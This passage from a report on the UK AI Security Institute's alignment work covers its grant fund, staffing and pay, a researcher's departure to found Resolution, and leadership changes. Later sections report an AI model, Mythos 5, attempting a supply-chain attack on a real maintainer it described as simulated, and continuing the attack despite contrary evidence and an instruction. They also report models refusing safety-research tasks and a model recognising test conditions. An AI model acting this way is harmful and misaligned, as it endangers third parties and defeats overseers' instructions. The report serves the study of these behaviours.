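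The 60 awards averaged £450,000 each, from a total of £27 million. By Irving's figures, the average would have been about £300,000, because the original £15 million plus his shortfall came to about £30 million for some 100 projects. Larger proposals may have done better, or budgets may have grown during the four weeks of revision. The £27 million may also include computing credits, in which case the average cash grant was smaller. The new money nearly filled the gap, yet about 40 shortlisted proposals got nothing, so lack of money probably wasn't the only reason for turning them down.

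The awards also funded work on topics other than debate. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives, including what an AI system is allowed to remember, could shape its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, received a grant for Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also advised the fund. AISI said that the advisers guided the fund's direction and that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

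### Money from AI companies

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money did not "influence the existing process" and only let the fund support more projects that had already been vetted. This is believable because the team had drawn up its list of promising proposals before OpenAI's grant was announced.

The fund's rules, however, allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria", and final decisions would take these reviews into account. Anthropic and Amazon had backed the fund since its launch, so they could have influenced its decisions from the beginning. There is no evidence that any company used this influence to favour or block a project, but the fund's independence from companies depended more on how its backers chose to behave than on its rules.

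### New research and the second round

By September 2026 researchers were publishing work on the kinds of question the fund had set out, though it is not always clear whether a grant paid for it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied a technique in which developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave, before the training that turns it into an assistant. Developers hope the model will then behave well in situations that the assistant training does not cover.

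The researchers invented a shipping business whose dispatcher could either follow a charter of fair-trading rules or maximise profit. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (fragments of words) about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the second stage of training with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour profit. After this, the model followed the charter in 13 per cent of conflicts, although it still endorsed the charter about as often when asked.

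In another test they demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules in the later training. The larger of two models followed the other two rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without the charter documents. The documents raised the smaller model's figure only from 26 to 37 per cent. Baines and colleagues concluded that the technique helps when later training is thorough but does not make up for gaps in it. They acknowledged that AI companies may use the technique differently.

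In 2026, Bergemann and colleagues also published a paper on giving AI systems incentives to be honest and obedient, a subject close to that of their grant.

When ministers announced the awards in February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason, but said AISI expected to offer further academic grants.

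## Leadership, hiring and the departures of 2026

In August 2026, AISI wrote that a second round of grants was unlikely that year. By then the Alignment Team had lost the scientist who led its research and at least two other members. They had left to start a nonprofit, which later secured several times as much money as the Alignment Project had raised. AISI kept recruiting for alignment work, but the two alignment jobs on its job board that October were for testing existing models and for working out how AI agents could cause harm.

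### Who ran the team

Benjamin Hilton managed the team as Head of Alignment, while Irving, who knew the AI companies, led its research. Hilton had worked at the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the Department for International Trade, and at 80,000 Hours had written a guide to careers in technical AI safety. The team also included Jacob Pfau, who worked on the debate safety case, and Alex Holness-Tofts.

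The AI Security Institute's *Research Manager* advert of May 2025 described the team as new and placed it in a Solutions Group with the Control and Safeguards teams. The manager would look after complexity theorists, game theorists, machine learning scientists and learning theorists, who study mathematically what a system can learn from data. The manager would also help recruit more of these researchers, whom the advert described as "often world-leading experts in their domain".

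The Alignment Team's headcount is not public and is hard to estimate from the growth of AISI as a whole. The institute went from dozens to hundreds of staff in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which hired its new chief executive from AISI in 2026. Job adverts show that AISI wanted the team to grow, but not how many people it hired.

### How AISI paid technical staff

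AISI paid its researchers a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". According to AISI's *Careers* page, the allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like. The jobs fell outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists because, AISI said, they required deep expertise in frontier AI safety.

*Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, an AI Security Institute job advert from March 2026, gives the full salary scale, which started at £65,000. A researcher at the top level received £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. AISI also paid 28.97 per cent of the base into the researcher's pension, about £19,900, which brought the whole package to roughly £164,900. The same rate on the full salary would have been about £42,000.

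In a later advert for its Red Team, *Expression of Interest*, the AI Security Institute raised the top base salary to £74,605 and cut the allowance to £70,395. The total was still £145,000, as in May 2025, and the researcher gained only about £1,700 a year in pension contributions.

### Irving's departure

On 15 May 2026 Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he would start a nonprofit for alignment research. He would continue to advise AISI. He had mixed feelings about leaving, called the job his favourite to date, and invited experienced research directors to take it over. He gave no sign of a dispute with the institute or ministers. He thought working in government had become easier, because people who get results tend to be given more freedom.

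His job had also changed since 2024. At first, most of his technical advising was on safety cases. By the end, he was spending about 80 per cent of it across most of AISI's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and only about 20 per cent on alignment. He enjoyed the variety, but he would return to alignment at the nonprofit. He planned to pursue several approaches at once because he did not think any single one was very likely to work.

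### From Sequent to Resolution

The nonprofit launched on 10 June as Sequent and later changed its name to Resolution. It brought members of the Alignment Team together with Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. The theory is a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn and generalise. Resolution's launch post lists Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts among the founders, along with four people from Timaeus: Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. More researchers from both groups were joining, but the post does not name or count them. The founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley and others working remotely from cities such as London and Melbourne.

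Much of the research plan resembles the Alignment Team's agenda. Developers can watch how a model behaves in training and in tests, but they need to know how it will behave on long tasks in the outside world, where they have much less control. The founders wanted principled reasons for expecting good behaviour to carry over. They kept the idea of asymptotic guarantees but did not expect to prove them for neural networks. They planned to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

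The debate work had left open whether training would find the honest strategy at all. Timaeus could help with this because a theory of learning might predict which strategies training can reach. Resolution's founders thought such exchanges would happen too slowly if the researchers stayed in separate organisations and compared notes every six months.

The larger change was a heavy bet on using AI to do the research. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute thought that researchers might automate some parts of alignment, but that obstacles could prevent them from automating others. By June 2026 AI models could run experiments and had started to make progress on open problems in mathematics. Resolution's founders argued that theory suits automation because proofs give researchers a way besides experiments to weed out results that only look like progress. But they were not confident that automation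 would work in time. Models make mistakes, and these are hardest to catch in work that depends on judgement, such as choosing which theorem is worth proving.

### The $160 million grant

At its launch, the nonprofit hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. It then received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. $108 million of the grant is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. Resolution reported that the grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

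The Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million at $1.33 to the pound. Resolution rounds the fund up to £30 million in its launch post. The unconditional part of the new grant is three times the size of the UK fund, and the whole grant is more than four times the size. It is also about 13 times what Transformer estimated the same funder spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

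AISI divided its fund among 60 projects, run mostly by people who already had jobs at universities and other institutions, while Resolution will spend most of its grant on its own staff and computing, and a small amount on outside research and shared infrastructure. Resolution promises pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it will not match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

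AISI's own budget for all its work is £66 million (about $88 million) a year, according to its *About* page. Resolution's grant will presumably have to last several years, so the amount it can spend each year may be much closer to AISI's budget than the full grant is. Resolution depends on a single funder for now, but hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show results.

### Why the founders wanted to be independent

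The founders wrote that the obvious alternative was to join an AI company, which would have given them better access to models and solved many of their security problems. They gave two reasons for staying outside. First, they "might need to yell" if their research turned up only obstacles to alignment, and they could warn people more loudly from outside. Second, they thought safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that people who joined a company to try something else would find it hard to resist more urgent work on current models.

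Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed in *Import AI 461* that independence would let the new organisation raise the alarm about what the leading companies were doing. Anthropic is one of those companies, so his endorsement carries some weight.

Neither reason is an argument against working in government, and the founders did not argue against it. Their case for a new organisation was mainly about scale. They wanted theorists and engineers in one place, enough money for automated research, and security good enough for companies to trust them with their newest models. They also acknowledged that the field is short of experienced people who can found and lead research teams, and that a large new employer might make the shortage worse. They did not plan to hire researchers who still needed a lot of mentoring, which could leave fewer openings for people at the start of their careers.

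Irving had changed his mind about safety research outside AI companies while he was at AISI. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the safety work he cared about seemed to need a company's models and computing power. He later called this view "a bad take". Some work does need them, such as full-scale training experiments, but people inside a company can easily come to believe that only this work matters. He attributed the narrow range of company research partly to culture and "a dose of groupthink".

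He also still believed in working for a government, and said recent events had made him more optimistic about it. In his first days at AISI he had checked the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises AI companies made to governments in May 2024. More recently, AISI's test results for Anthropic's Mythos model had attracted wide attention in the British and other governments. He said much more of this influence happened out of public view, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge.

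These positions are compatible. Irving thought some of AISI's work was valuable because it was done in government, and some simply because AISI was an independent group of talented people. The team's theoretical research is probably mostly of the second kind, since a theorem about debate is equally valid if a nonprofit proves it. The Alignment Project made more use of AISI's position in government, because a nonprofit would probably find it harder to bring Canadian and Australian public bodies into a fund alongside competing companies.

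### The alignment work that stayed

AISI has two groups with similar names. The Alignment Team worked on methods for making future systems safe. The Alignment Red Team tests models that companies have already built, looking for signs that they deceive people, sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of a company's control. It is part of the Red Team, whose other two groups attack AI control measures and safeguards against misuse. It shares its findings with the companies and with governments, and works with the companies' safety staff on training and monitoring.

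This testing was under way well before Irving left. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, although two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with safety research. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute cautioned that the method could miss sabotage by a sophisticated model, which might attempt it only when confident of success.

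The Red Team's best-known alignment work is its investigation of Mythos 5's supply-chain attack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking test with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, and its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and had described the maintainer as simulated.

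Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation without an internet connection. They added more and more evidence to the model's working notes that the maintainer was a real person. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm a real person. But when they had it resume the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces of evidence in its notes. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

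Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though Mythos 5 showed it most consistently. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack in these runs, but the researchers suspected this was partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. They thought training might favour reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning is sound. They could not confirm this because only the companies have the details of the training. AISI worked closely with Anthropic on the investigation and arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to review the incident.

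The Alignment Team started with honesty because it hoped people could rely on an honest system's answers when judging whether it was safe. But Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when asked directly and still attacked when it resumed the task with the same notes, so a truthful answer does not show how a model will act. A debate about the attack itself might have exposed the bad reasoning, but someone would first have had to think of holding one.

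### A team for modelling risks

Hilton had begun building another team, Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations, before Irving left. AISI was advertising jobs on the team by 12 January 2026, and the March advert listed Hilton as the hiring manager and Irving as an adviser. The team was to work out in detail how AI agents could cause harm and what the government could do about it. AISI thought researchers understood these risks much less well than those from cyber-attacks or chemical and biological weapons.

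One proposed project was to take a scenario, such as a model that pretends to be aligned while a company uses it internally, and set out each step needed for it to cause harm. The researchers would then tell AISI's testers which experiments would best show whether those steps were possible. They would also assess countermeasures, including monitoring, containment and controls on computing power, with help from the national security agencies. Much of this work depends on being inside government, unlike a proof about debate.

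The advert described the Alignment Team as one of several groups that the new team would work with, so AISI evidently meant the two to be separate. By October, AISI's job board listed the job of leading the risk modelling team under "Alignment" and a job on the Alignment Red Team under "Red Team". None of the eight openings was for someone to develop alignment methods. This fits with a shift towards testing and risk analysis, although existing staff may have continued developing them. The Alignment Project's grants were still paying for outside research on alignment methods.

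### Changes at the top of AISI

AISI's senior leadership changed almost completely between the autumn of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, left first. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the appointment confirmed the institute's focus on national security.

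In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and divided its work among other departments. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*. This put it closer to the Prime Minister than it had been under the Technology Secretary. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce within a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. The new director was Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who had helped set up the institute. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. He had been head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later led AISI's research and testing teams.

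Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer and as the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gave personal circumstances as the reason. She stayed at the institute as vice-chair and became a security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

AISI has not publicly named a new Chief Scientist. Its leadership page, updated after Leung changed roles, lists two research directors. Chris Summerfield runs a laboratory at Oxford that studies how people process information, and Pawan Mudigonda worked at Google DeepMind on AlphaEvolve, a system that uses AI to discover better algorithms. The page lists neither of them as responsible for alignment. In October AISI was also inviting potential research directors to express interest.

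It is less clear who leads the alignment work. Hilton was not among Resolution's named founders, and Hilton's undated forum profile still lists the job as Head of Alignment. AISI's leadership page lists no one in that post, and AISI has not announced who replaced Irving as the team's research lead.
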